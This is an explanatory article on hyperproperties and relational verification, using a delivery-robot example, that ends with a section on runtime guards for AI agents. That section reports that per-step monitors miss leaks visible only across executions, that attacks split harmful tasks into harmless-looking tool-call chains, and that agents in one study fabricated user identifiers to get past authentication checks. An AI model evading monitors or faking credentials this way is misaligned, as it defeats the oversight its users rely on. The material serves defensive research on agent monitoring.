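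### Splitting a requirement into two parts

Many requirements are neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness. Suppose a secret must not affect a program's result or whether the program prints one. The officer runs the program twice with the same public input and different secrets. If only one run has printed a result so far, she cannot conclude that the requirement is violated, because the other run may still print the same result. The requirement is therefore not hypersafety. But if the runs print different results, nothing that happens later can repair the violation, so the requirement is not hyperliveness either.

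It is the intersection of two simpler requirements. "Two such runs never print different results" is 2-safety, and "if one such run prints a result, so does the other" is hyperliveness. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty H is the intersection of a hypersafety part S and a hyperliveness part L. They adapt Alpern and Schneider's construction for trace properties, with systems in place of executions and finite sets of beginnings in place of single ones:

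- S contains every system for which each finite set of observed beginnings could also have come from a system in H.
- L contains every system in H and every system outside S.

The theorem separates what tests can refute from what they cannot. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a medical information system that must keep patients' records confidential and eventually notify patients when somebody has accessed their records. If we interpret confidentiality as observational determinism, two executions can expose a breach. No finite test can expose a missing notification, because the notification might still arrive, so the officer needs some other argument that the system meets the notification requirement.

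The theorem doesn't give the number of executions needed to refute the hypersafety part, and there may be no fixed number. If H is hyperliveness, the theorem doesn't help a tester, because S then contains every system and no observation can refute it. The theorem also doesn't provide a general method of proof. Checking k-safety reduces to checking a safety property of k copies of the system, but Clarkson and Schneider left open whether comparably complete methods exist for hyperliveness and for hypersafety without a fixed k. Beutner and Finkbeiner have since automated proofs for some software requirements that, like generalized noninterference, combine "for all" with "there is".

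### What the officer may conclude

The table shows what follows from black-box tests of each class of requirement.

| Class | Example | If she finds a violation | If she finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-safety | Delivery by minute 10 | One beginning refutes the plan for good | Other executions, or later steps, may violate the requirement |
| k-safety with k > 1 | The board does not depend on the diagnosis (k = 2) | At most k beginnings together refute the plan for good | Groups of k executions that she has not compared may violate it |
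| Hypersafety without a fixed k | The computer never outputs all the shares of any secret | Finitely many beginnings refute the system for good | Even if every group of 100 executions passes, a group of 101 may not |
| Hyperliveness | Mean response time, generalized noninterference | This cannot happen, because a compliant system could have produced anything she sees | This was certain from the start, so it is no evidence of compliance |
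| Neither | Confidential records with notification of patients | She has refuted the hypersafety part, and therefore the whole requirement | The hypersafety part may still fail, and the test says nothing about the hyperliveness part |

The officer needs information that a black box does not provide to prove that no violation exists, even if she has found none. If she knows that the robot's plan is deterministic and that there are only eight world states, watching all eight errands is enough for requirement A, but not quite for B. In executions 5 and 6, the robot stands at the broken lift and the board is empty. However long she watches, the robot might still move on and post a time in only one of them, so she has to read the plan to rule that out.

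## How can a requirement on all pairs of executions be proved?

The safety officer has the robot's plan, so she can reason about all its executions. The standard proof methods deal with one execution at a time, but requirement B (the time on the board does not depend on the diagnosis) concerns pairs. To use these methods, she can write a new program in which each execution contains two executions of the plan, and prove an ordinary trace property of the new program.

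### Two copies of the plan

*Secure information flow by self-composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2011) uses this method to prove confidentiality. In the simplest form of the method, the officer copies the program, renames every variable in the copy, and runs the copy after the original. She assumes that the public inputs of the two are equal and assumes nothing about the secret ones. If she can prove that the public outputs are equal, they reveal nothing about the secret inputs.

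The robot's plan for days when the lift works has four lines. The variable "ward" is 1 or 2, "infectious" is 1 for an infectious diagnosis and 0 for an ordinary one, and := gives a variable a new value.

1. time := 3
2. time := time + ward
3. if infectious = 1, then time := time + 2
4. board := time

The self-composition has eight lines. The officer works through them from the top and notes what must be true after each.

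| Line | Instruction | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | time := 3 | time = 3 |
| 2 | time := time + ward | time = 3 + ward |
| 3 | if infectious = 1, then time := time + 2 | time = 3 + ward + 2 · infectious |
| 4 | board := time | board = 3 + ward + 2 · infectious |
| 1′ | time′ := 3 | time′ = 3 |
| 2′ | time′ := time′ + ward′ | time′ = 3 + ward′ |
| 3′ | if infectious′ = 1, then time′ := time′ + 2 | time′ = 3 + ward′ + 2 · infectious′ |
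| 4′ | board′ := time′ | board′ = 3 + ward′ + 2 · infectious′ |

She has assumed that ward = ward′, so

board − board′ = 2 · (infectious − infectious′).

The proof succeeds only if this difference is 0 for every pair of diagnoses. It is −2 if the first parcel is ordinary and the second is infectious. With ward 1, the boards then show minute 4 and minute 6, which are executions 1 and 2 from the original table. The failed proof therefore yields a matched pair that refutes the plan.

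Suppose the hospital repairs line 3 by making the robot wait in the lobby for 2 minutes whenever the parcel is ordinary:

3. if infectious = 1, then time := time + 2 (detour), otherwise time := time + 2 (wait)

Both branches now lead to time = 5 + ward. After line 4, board = 5 + ward, and after line 4′, board′ = 5 + ward′. Since the wards are equal, the boards are equal too. This completes the proof, whose length does not grow with the number of wards.

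This version of the method compares final states, so it misses leaks that arise when a program never finishes. For example, a plan might have the robot deliver ordinary parcels but wait in the lobby forever with infectious ones. If either copy has an infectious parcel, the combined program never finishes, so there are no final boards to compare. The plan therefore passes, even though an empty board reveals the diagnosis.

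### From two copies to k copies

The officer can also run the copies in step, line 1 with line 1′ and so on, which often makes the proof easier. For the repaired plan, she only has to show that time = time′ remains true after each pair of lines, so she doesn't need a formula for the time itself. Even if line 2 contained a complicated calculation of walking distances, the results would agree as long as both copies did the same calculation with the same ward.

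Clarkson and Schneider report that Barthe and colleagues had already allowed any way of combining the copies that meets certain conditions, including running them in parallel. Tachio Terauchi and Alex Aiken then extended self-composition from secrecy to all 2-safety properties. Their definition covers only deterministic programs and ignores executions that never end. Clarkson and Schneider removed these restrictions and generalized the result from two executions to k.

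Let T be a system's set of executions, and let Tᵏ be the set of all combinations of k executions from T running side by side. For every k-safety requirement H there is a safety property P such that

T ∈ H ⇔ Tᵏ ⊆ P.

P rules out every combined execution whose k components, up to some moment, form conclusive evidence against H. If the system violates H, at most k beginnings are enough to form such evidence, so some combination of k executions contains it. For requirement B, k is 2, and P requires that the two boards never differ when the wards and the lifts agree.

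The theorem lets the officer prove k-safety with the standard method for safety, which is to look for an invariant of the combined system, such as time = time′. Clarkson and Schneider call the method relatively complete, meaning that such a proof exists whenever the requirement holds, provided the officer can settle the mathematical facts that come up along the way.

The time needed depends on the number of combined states. A system with a million states has 10¹² pairs of states, which a computer checking a million pairs a second would finish in about 12 days. For a 3-safety requirement, it would have to check 10¹⁸ triples, which would take about 32,000 years at the same rate. These are worst cases, since many combinations never occur and a proof with formulas need not list states at all.

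### When step checks are enough

Goguen and Meseguer published another method in 1984, two years after they defined noninterference. It consists of unwinding conditions, checks on single steps that together prove noninterference for histories of any length.

Suppose the state of the hospital's information system consists of the doctor's note on a patient and the posted visiting hours. A visitor can ask for the hours, the doctor can mark the patient as infectious, and the receptionist can extend the hours by one hour. The doctor's command is secret and the receptionist's is public. The officer first decides which states count as alike for the visitor, and she writes s ~ s′ if s and s′ have the same posted hours. She then checks three conditions for all states s and s′:

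- **Answers:** if s ~ s′, the visitor gets the same answer in both.
- **Public steps:** if s ~ s′, the same public command leads from them to two states that are also alike.
- **Secret steps:** a secret command leads from s to a state that is like s.

The proof compares a history with its purged version, which omits the secret commands. Both runs begin in the same state. When the next entry in the history is a secret command, only the unpurged run takes a step, and the condition on secret steps keeps the two states alike. When the entry is a public command, both runs take a step, and the condition on public steps keeps the states alike. By induction, the states are still alike at the end of a history of any length, so the visitor gets the same answer in both runs, as noninterference requires.

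Suppose the system also has a public command called "refresh", which runs every night and sets the hours to "2 to 4" if the patient is infectious and to "2 to 6" otherwise. The conditions on answers and secret steps still hold, because the doctor's command doesn't change the posted hours. The condition on public steps fails, because two states with the same hours but different notes can have different hours after "refresh".

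A step check along one execution cannot detect this. The doctor is allowed to write a note, and the "2 to 4" that the system later posts is a valid entry for visiting hours, so both steps pass. Unwinding conditions also check one step at a time, but they compare the same step from two states, for every two states that are alike, including states nobody has observed. In this sense, step checks are enough to prove a relational requirement.

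Noce (2026) explains that such conditions are useful because the definition of noninterference refers to sequences of actions of any length, while unwinding needs only individual actions. With 20 commands, there are about 10 trillion sequences of length ten. If the system has 1,000 states, checking the condition on public steps takes at most 20 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 20 million comparisons, which cover sequences of every length.

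The difficult part is choosing the relation ~. Suppose the receptionist can enter new hours as a draft, and "refresh" posts the draft. No secret is involved, but the condition on public steps fails if the officer counts states as alike whenever their posted hours match. Two such states can have different drafts, and "refresh" would then post different hours. She also has to require that the drafts match, even though the visitor can't see a draft yet. A failed check can mean that the system leaks or that she has chosen the wrong relation. It can also be a false alarm from a state the system can never reach, unless she has proved such states unreachable and excluded them.

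*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) treats policies like the one that lets the doctor's information reach visitors only through the receptionist. The purge must then keep any of the doctor's commands that reach the visitor through the receptionist. The condition on public steps is also weaker. It applies to a command from the receptionist only if the two states look the same to both her and the visitor, because she may send different messages if she has read different notes in the two states.

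### Program logics for several runs

In the proofs about the four-line plan, the officer wrote down what holds after each line. Hoare logic makes this procedure precise. Its statements have the form {P} C {Q}, meaning that if P holds before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Relational program logics let P and Q refer to more than one run. In the Cartesian Hoare logic that Marcelo Sousa and Isil Dillig introduced in 2016, they can refer to k runs of the same program. Requirement B for the four-line plan becomes

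{ward₁ = ward₂} plan {board₁ = board₂},

where the numbers distinguish the runs.

A program that decides which of two patients is more urgent must be consistent across runs. If it puts Anna before Ben and Ben before Carl, it must also put Anna before Carl, or nobody can sort the waiting list. Stating or checking this requirement takes three runs, one for each comparison.

These logics let the prover choose how to line up the two runs. If both runs go through a loop the same number of times, she can take them through it together and prove that if they agree before an iteration, they still agree after it. If she had to finish the first run before starting the second, she would have to describe everything the loop does.

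### Writing requirements in HyperLTL

HyperLTL is a language for stating hyperproperties so that a computer can check them. It builds on linear temporal logic, in which G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment from now on". HyperLTL adds ∀π, "for every execution π", and ∃π, "for some execution π". A subscript shows which execution a statement is about. Beutner and Finkbeiner write two secrecy requirements using three true-or-false variables: l for the public input, h for the secret input and o for the output.

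Observational determinism is the requirement that executions with the same public input look the same to an outsider:

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

For the robot on a day with a working lift, l could stand for "the parcel is for ward 1" and o for "the board shows a time". Executions 1 and 2 violate the formula at minute 4, when o is true in one and false in the other.

The other requirement is McLean's noninference. For every execution there must be one that looks the same to an outsider and in which the secret input has a fixed dummy value, here "false":

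∀π. ∃π′. G ((o_π ↔ o_π′) ∧ (l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ ¬h_π′)

Let h mean "the diagnosis is infectious". The original plan violates this formula too, because no ordinary parcel for ward 1 arrives at minute 6. The coin-tossing robot, which takes the detour on heads whatever the diagnosis, satisfies it.

Noninference prevents an observer from learning that a patient is infectious, but not from learning that a patient isn't. Suppose the robot tosses the coin for ordinary parcels and always takes the detour with infectious ones. Each infectious execution then has an ordinary lookalike, and each ordinary execution is its own lookalike, so the plan satisfies noninference. But a visitor who reads "minute 4" knows that the patient is not infectious. To hide that as well, the hospital needs a stronger formula.

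Before trying to prove that a plan meets a requirement, it makes sense to check whether any plan can. For example, if both diagnoses occur, no plan can satisfy an officer who demands that the board never depend on the diagnosis and that it always differ between the two. Such contradictions are hard to spot in longer formulas. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) presents FOLHyper, a tool that searches for them by translating HyperLTL into first-order logic, which has good automatic provers. In the paper's experiments, FOLHyper was particularly useful for proving that a formula cannot be satisfied.

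### The cost of "for all, there is"

In model checking, a computer determines whether a system, given as a finite set of states and transitions, satisfies a formula. For HyperLTL, the computation required depends most on how often the formula switches between ∀ and ∃.

Observational determinism applies to all pairs of executions, with no switch from "for all" to "there exists". It can therefore be checked by composing the system with itself and running an ordinary model checker on the result. The main drawback is the larger number of states.

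Noninference switches once. AutoHyper, a checker that Beutner and Finkbeiner presented in 2023, handles such a formula in three stages, which Pacheco (2026), in *OmegaHyper*, describes:

1. It translates the part after the quantifiers into an automaton, a finite machine that reads two executions side by side and accepts the pairs that match.
2. It combines this automaton with the system and removes π′. The new automaton reads one execution and accepts it if the system has a partner for it.
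3. It checks that the new automaton accepts every execution of the system. To do so, it can build the complement, an automaton that accepts precisely the executions without a partner, and look for an execution of the system among them.

Building the complement takes the most computation, because its size can grow exponentially. If n states became 2ⁿ, ten states would become 1,024 after one switch and 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits, after two. Every further switch can add another exponential, so the computation required is nonelementary in the number of switches, which means that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds it for all formulas. According to Pacheco, most published test problems have at most one switch.

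HyperLTL compares executions moment by moment, which is right if the observer has a clock. For observers without one, an extension allows executions to advance at different speeds. Pacheco notes that model checking for this extension is undecidable in general, so no program can always give the correct answer.

### Choosing the matching execution

A proof of observational determinism has to show that no two executions with the same public input look different. A proof of noninference has to supply a partner for every execution, and there may be infinitely many executions. A finite proof can use a strategy, a rule that builds the partner π′ of an execution π step by step, using the steps of π so far.

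Finding a rule that works whatever happens is a planning problem, and Beutner and Finkbeiner translate HyperLTL formulas into such problems. Each state of the planning problem records the positions of π and π′ and their progress toward satisfying the formula. An agent chooses the steps of π′, while π moves unpredictably. If the agent has a plan that succeeds whatever π does, the system satisfies the formula.

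The type of plan depends on the formula. If the formula demands that something happen eventually, the agent needs a strong plan, which reaches the goal in every execution. Noninference demands that something hold at every moment, so the agent is never finished. Beutner and Finkbeiner therefore add an artificial goal. While the two executions match, the goal is one possible outcome of every step, and after a mismatch it is unreachable. A plan is then strong cyclic, meaning that it always keeps the goal reachable, exactly when it never allows a mismatch.

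In the paper's small example, a signal is on or off at each step, and for every execution π there must be another that repeats π's signal one step later. The agent can produce this second execution by always copying π's signal from the previous step.

The method can also fail on systems that satisfy the formula, so although a successful plan proves the formula, the lack of one does not refute it. For example, the coin-tossing robot might run two errands to ward 1, π and π′, where the agent controls π′, the one with the ordinary parcel. Whatever side the coin shows for π, an errand with the same side exists, so the formula holds. But both coins fall at the same moment, so the agent has to choose a side for π′ before it knows the side for π. It cannot be sure of a match and therefore has no successful plan. Beutner and Finkbeiner suggest using prophecies, which give the agent information about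 what π will do later.

Formulas with only ∃ need none of this. To show that a system violates observational determinism, the planner looks for two executions with the same public input and different outputs. It controls both, so this is an ordinary search for a sequence of actions, and the result is the matched pair the officer wants to see.

One attraction of planning is that planners describe states compactly. For a formula with n executions, a system with L locations and an automaton with Q states, a full list of combinations has Lⁿ · Q entries. A planner can record each execution's location separately, which takes about n · L + Q facts. With two executions, 1,000 locations and five automaton states, there are 5 million combinations but only 2,005 facts. The planner still has to search among the combinations, but it can choose which ones to examine.

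Beutner and Finkbeiner compared a prototype, HyPlan, with a method that treats verification as a game and lists all combinations. They used existing system models and random formulas. For formulas of the form "for all, there is", HyPlan was faster on six of the nine models reported, slower on two and equally fast on one. On the largest model, it took 5.1 seconds and the game method took 21.0. Its advantage was clearest on large models, where listing the combinations takes the most computation. Because the formulas were random, the test measured speed and did not establish how often the agent lacks a plan even though the security requirement holds.

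### Tools and results from 2025 and 2026

Pacheco's OmegaHyper keeps AutoHyper's algorithm but tries to avoid building large automata. It splits formulas into parts, merges states that behave alike, and drops variables from the list of states if they never change. One of its test programs has a secret PIN and an internal number that counts down. The program repeatedly compares the two, and the outcome determines the order in which two other parts run, which affects a public result. The requirement is that for every execution in which all parts keep getting their turn, there is another with a different PIN and the same final result.

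With three-bit numbers, OmegaHyper found a violation in 0.7 seconds. An execution with PIN 001 ends with the result 010, which no other PIN can produce. AutoHyper didn't get an answer. If the PIN starts out larger than the internal number, the two can never become equal, and OmegaHyper proved in half a second that the program meets the requirement in this case. Even this toy program has 9,342 states in total, but OmegaHyper needed 731, which it reduced to 606.

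Pacheco compared six tools on 120 test problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem on a laptop. Three of the tools, including OmegaHyper and AutoHyper, search the whole set of states. The other three are bounded, meaning they search executions only up to a maximum length. Bounded tools are good at finding short violations but can seldom prove that there are no violations. OmegaHyper solved all but seven of the problems, including 37 that no bounded tool solved. Of those 37, 34 required a proof that no counterexample or other witness exists.

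Two related problems about generalized noninterference illustrate the difference. The first violates the requirement, and its combined copies have around 10¹⁵ reachable states. The bounded tool HyperLasso found a violation in half a second, while OmegaHyper needed 729 seconds. The second has around 10¹⁴ reachable states in its combined copies and satisfies the requirement, which OmegaHyper proved in 84 seconds. None of the bounded tools reached a conclusion on it. Someone who suspects a leak should therefore start with a bounded tool and turn to a complete one if the bounded tool finds nothing.

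These are one developer's measurements of his own tool. Only two of the 120 formulas switch between ∀ and ∃ more than once, so the results provide little evidence about the formulas that should be hardest. Every tool failed on the same three problems, which have 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ combined states. All three systems satisfy their requirements, so the tools would have had to find a proof.

Other recent work makes the methods easier to use. According to *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025), existing HyperLTL checkers accepted only low-level descriptions of automata, circuits or state machines. The paper presents HyperPardinus, which lets users state such requirements in an extension of the logic behind Alloy 6, a language for sketching designs. *TAPAAL HyperLTL* (2025) describes a checker for Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places to represent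 processes that run at the same time. When a requirement fails, the checker returns the executions that together break it, and the user can replay them on screen.

### What the proofs take for granted

All these methods prove something about a description of the robot and its surroundings. The proof for the repaired plan assumes that visitors see only the board, but a visitor in the lobby can watch the robot wait there for 2 minutes and conclude that the parcel is ordinary. The proof is still correct, but the officer's description leaves out that visitors can see the robot waiting.

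The four lines also assume that the detour takes exactly 2 minutes. If a crowded corridor makes it take 3, the board shows minute 7 for an infectious parcel to ward 1 and minute 6 for an ordinary one, so someone reading the board can again tell them apart. If she added the crowd to the model as another fact that may vary, the proof would fail, and she would learn that a fixed wait is not enough. But a computer cannot identify the facts she has forgotten to include.

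The robot also has to run the plan that the officer's proof covers. A programmer who sees no reason for the instruction to wait in the lobby may delete it to save 2 minutes. This restores the original plan, and the proof no longer applies. The officer has to repeat the proof after every change, unless she knows that the change only removes executions, which cannot break a hypersafety requirement.

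Finally, she needs the plan itself. Self-composition copies its lines, unwinding examines every possible step from every state, and a model checker takes its states and transitions as input. If the manufacturer delivers the robot without revealing the plan, she can only test matched pairs of executions.

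## Do the guards on AI agents compare executions?

Nobody can read the plan of an AI agent built on a language model, because the model chooses each action from the text it has received so far, using a rule encoded in billions of numerical parameters. Developers therefore use guards, which check the agent's actions while it works. Most guards check one execution at a time. A few compare executions, but they do this to detect whether an attacker has hijacked the agent, not whether the agent is giving away a secret.

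### One tool call at a time

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to do things such as read a file or send an email. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes how a guard handles these calls. The guard keeps a record of everything in the current execution that its policy refers to, such as which confidential files the agent has opened. When the agent proposes a call, the guard suspends the call and works out what the record would be afterwards. If the policy permits that record, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the guard blocks the call and tells the agent, which can then try something else.

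Because the record can cover the whole execution so far, such a guard can do more than a simple step check. In one example, an agent is about to send an outside service a text that draws on two messages. A classifier gives one message a 45% chance of referring to a protected company and the other a 25% chance. A guard that ignores anything below 50% lets the call through. But the chance that at least one message refers to the company could be as high as 70%, so a guard that combines the two figures blocks the call.

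According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences shipped with tool-using agents are mostly rules that check one call at a time. The paper cites a type of attack that succeeds more than 90% of the time because it splits a harmful task into a chain of calls that are each harmless on their own.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a guard on a widely used programming agent. A classifier checks each tool call, which the user previously had to approve. According to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the classifier reviews the conversation and decides whether the action matches the user's request. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests to permit a single action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request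 in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier caught 89%.

These are a company's figures about its own product. The commands in the experiment were dangerous by themselves, so neither the testers nor the classifier had to consider what the agent would have done with the same request in other circumstances.

### How far the guarantees reach

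*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. The reviewers consider guards that work during execution the most mature way to enforce safety, but found that their guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. A guard that checks the next action cannot assess later actions the agent has not chosen yet. Other tools check a whole workflow in advance, one of them in less than a second for workflows with up to 5,000 nodes. However, they need a workflow fixed beforehand, and most deployed agents decide what to do as they go.

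The survey's definitions also cannot express a requirement like B (the time on the board does not depend on the diagnosis), which needs a second execution. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions, which satisfies a safety property if its one execution satisfies a formula. This is the simplest kind of plan, a fixed list carried out in a single world state. A survey of privacy in agents, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), concludes that there is still no way to state a privacy policy for a whole workflow and enforce it with a guarantee.

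Even when a requirement concerns only one execution, blocking bad steps does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a study of customer-service tasks, a guard intercepted non-compliant actions in up to 94% of episodes, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard blocked the direct route, the agents made up user identifiers to get past the authentication checks. Dantas and colleagues, who highlight the study, describe the 94% as the share of unsafe actions blocked, but an episode can contain several such actions, so the two measures are not the same.

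Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for this result their lowest rating, as they do for six of the other eight main claims they assess. The result comes from one study that used two fairly small models. Their review also has weaknesses, since a single reviewer selected the studies and a later check found ten eligible ones that the original search had missed.

### An assistant that may reveal when but not why

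Pandey and colleagues examine a requirement that does need a second execution to check. A scheduling assistant must schedule a team meeting. It can read its user's whole calendar, and it may tell her colleagues when she is busy but not why. In one execution, a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same busy slot contains a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both executions, so neither offer breaks a rule by itself. But a colleague who knows how the assistant behaves can infer from slot 11 that the user has an interview.

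The purpose rule forbids this. For all executions t and t′ of the assistant,

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

- low(t) is the declared purpose, here scheduling a meeting, together with any other inputs that are not sensitive.
- hi(t) is the sensitive context, here the full calendar. D selects the part of it that the purpose allows to matter, which is the list of free and busy slots.
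- obs(t) is what the assistant discloses. α selects the part that the policy cares about: the slots offered, any reason attached to them, the level of detail, and the recipient.

Requirement B has the same form, with the ward and the lift in place of the free and busy slots. The assistant's two executions differ only in the reason for a busy slot. Together they show that the assistant breaks the rule, so the rule is a 2-safety requirement.

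The rule matters only if the assistant has some choice. If only one slot were free and the assistant had to offer it in fixed wording, the reasons for the busy slots could not influence the offer. Pandey and colleagues expect useful assistants to have more freedom than this. They prove that whenever two permitted executions agree on everything that is allowed to influence the disclosure but disclose different things, no test of single executions is equivalent to the complete policy.

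### The theorem and the ways around it

In their main theorem, Pandey and colleagues prove that a guard cannot detect any violation of the purpose rule if it judges each execution by itself and never raises a false alarm. As with the robot's errands, each execution on its own could have come from a compliant assistant, so such a guard has to accept them all, even if it is the most capable language model.

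*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the tests used to evaluate agents. A security test's verdict should not depend on something irrelevant, such as a random seed. Detecting dependence on the seed requires comparing at least two runs with different seeds.

The condition that a guard never raises a false alarm is strict, because the guard has to accept whatever any compliant assistant might do, including assistants that nobody would build. Suppose the developers want their assistant to always offer the earliest free slot. A guard can then block slot 11 whenever slot 10 is free. This would be a false alarm for an assistant that always offered the latest free slot, because that assistant also satisfies the purpose rule. But if the developers never use such an assistant, this false alarm never occurs. The theorem proves that false alarms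 must be possible but doesn't show how often they happen.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to detect violations of the purpose rule has three options:

1. **Accept false alarms.** A guard could block every disclosure after the agent has read the reasons in the calendar, or it could use a milder rule like the one about the earliest slot.
2. **Audit the agent offline.** An auditor runs the assistant on calendars that have the same free slots and different reasons, and compares what it offers.
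3. **Compare executions during use.** Before an offer goes out, a guard could run the assistant again with a different reason in the calendar and hold the offer back if the two differ.

Each option has drawbacks. False alarms can prevent an agent from doing its job, as tests of guards against other kinds of attack show. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a guard called AgentWatcher cut successful attacks from 16% to zero on a set of 200 inputs, but the agent's utility score fell from 60% to 28%. An audit covers only the cases that the auditor thinks of. Comparing executions during use requires at least one extra execution per request, which must not send any real emails. If the agent behaves randomly, a single difference between two executions does not prove that the hidden reason caused it.

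### What existing guards observe

Pandey and colleagues checked whether six designs guard against eight kinds of failure. The failures include leaving the user's task, using data from a forbidden source, exceeding the user's consent, and breaking the purpose rule.

| Guard | What it observes | Kinds of failure covered, out of 8 | Compares executions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who approves each tool call | The current action | 0 | No |
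| Task Shield | The action and the goal of the task | 1 | No |
| RTBAS | Labels on data, and what depends on what | 3 | No |
| CaMeL | The flow of data and control, and permissions | 5 | No |
| Fides | Labels for secrecy and trustworthiness | 7 | No |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels, and where data came from | 7 | No |

Fides and SAFEFLOW cover everything except the purpose rule, although for one kind of failure they do so only with some false alarms.

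Pandey and colleagues scored these guards from their published designs, without running them. They credited each guard with the most its design could support, so one with a programming error might do worse than its score. The theorem already determines the result for the purpose rule, even though the zero for human approval seems harsh given that a user knows what she asked for and can notice an unrelated action. Running the guards could change that result only if one of them turned out to compare executions or raise false alarms.

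*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced Fides, acknowledges that although Fides stops secret data from flowing directly to outsiders, somebody who can observe the sequence of tool calls may still infer something about the data from the agent's decisions. The paper rejects full noninterference as too restrictive because, in practice, it would forbid the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after using one that might read a secret.

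At least one guard outside this group, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), does compare executions. It is designed to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. The guard runs the agent a second time with the same retrieved texts but replaces the user's task with a neutral prompt. If a tool call in the original execution closely resembles one in the second, it probably came from the retrieved texts and not from the user, so the guard raises an alarm. In tests with GPT-4o, a version that also added a defensive prompt let 0.32% of attacks succeed.

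This guard raises an alarm when two executions agree but should differ, which is the opposite of what the purpose rule requires. It also wouldn't catch the scheduling assistant, because the guard reuses the same calendar and never varies the hidden reason.

*AttriGuard* (2026) describes a guard that uses a similar test, checking whether the user's task would still justify a tool call if the retrieved texts could supply facts but not instructions. Such tests are difficult because legitimate actions also depend on retrieved texts, as when a user asks an agent to reply to whatever address an email gives. *Influence Is Not Authority* tested how well a score for what caused an action separates authorised actions from unauthorised ones. With the threshold set so that the guard flagged none of the legitimate actions tested, it caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with a Llama model and 18 of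 48 with a Gemma model. A guard that compares executions may therefore still have to trade false alarms against missed violations.

### Nine models as judges

Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to act as guards on the scheduling assistant. They wrote ten versions of the scenario with different slots, hidden reasons and wording, and gave each version to each model three times. In the step-by-step test, a model had to allow or block one action at a time. In the paired test, the same model saw both executions together. The table shows in how many of the 30 trials each model objected.

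| Model | Violating pair, step by step | Harmless pair, step by step | Forwarding to an outsider | Violating pair, both executions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 0 | 30 | 17 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The other six include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the harmless pairs, the assistant offered the same slot in both executions. Kimi-K2.6 flagged 3 of the 180 steps in the violating pairs and a similar number in the harmless ones, so it was probably just a little more cautious. All nine models blocked every attempt to follow an injected instruction to forward information to an outsider, so they were not simply approving everything.

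The zeros in the first column do not follow from the theorem, because a model that blocked every offer would have stopped all 30 violating pairs, along with all 30 harmless ones. In the experiment, current models given one action at a time were not that strict. The 30 trials are weaker evidence than 30 different cases would be, because the three repetitions tested only whether a model's answers were stable.

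The last column shows that most models recognise the problem when they are shown both executions, though Llama-4-Maverick missed it in 13 of 30 trials. The column covers only violating pairs, so a model that objected to every pair would also score 30. The table therefore doesn't show how many false alarms these models would raise as auditors.

In a further test, Pandey and colleagues built the scheduling assistant in LangGraph, a widely used framework for agents. They added a guard that checked each action's permissions, purpose labels, data origin, and consent. The guard allowed all three actions in both executions, although the assistant offered a different slot in each. They do not regard this as a flaw in LangGraph. The difference might come from a harmless way of choosing between two free slots, a deliberate signal, or an injected instruction, and checking each action separately cannot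 reveal which.

### A failure that one execution reveals

An agent can also break a rule through several harmless actions in the same execution. Suppose a user lets her assistant reveal at most three of her busy slots. It reveals two to Anna and then two others to Ben. Each message is within the limit, but together they reveal four slots. A guard that adds up what the agent has disclosed so far can detect this without a second execution. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) examines failures of this kind that happen without an attacker, when each part of a workflow follows its own rules but the parts together break a rule for the whole.

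Pandey and colleagues tested this with a live agent, the model Qwen3-30B, on a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. They ran the task 60 times under each of three conditions:

| Guard | Executions that exceeded the user's consent, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Checks each action against the declared purpose | 20 |
| Adds up disclosures | 0 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. The second guard could hardly do better, because each disclosure served the declared purpose and only the total exceeded the limit. The guard that added up disclosures stopped every violation and blocked none of the 120 control executions, in which the agent did nothing wrong. This guard applies the same limit that defines a violation, so its perfect score mainly confirms that it works as designed. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

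*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes a guard that works on the same principle. The guard tracks how sensitive the data in a session have become, and before each tool call it checks whether the call could carry protected data out of the organisation. To catch an agent that spread its disclosures over several sessions, a guard would have to keep its totals from one session to the next.

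Adding up disclosures does not help with the scheduling assistant. It makes one permitted offer in each of its two executions, so the totals are the same.

### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6

Pandey and colleagues tried the second of their three options, an offline audit, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They fixed the experiment's design in advance and gave the model calendars with the same free slots but different hidden reasons. They also required the model to share its availability in most trials, because an assistant that refuses to answer leaks nothing but is useless. They found no leak in 80 trials.

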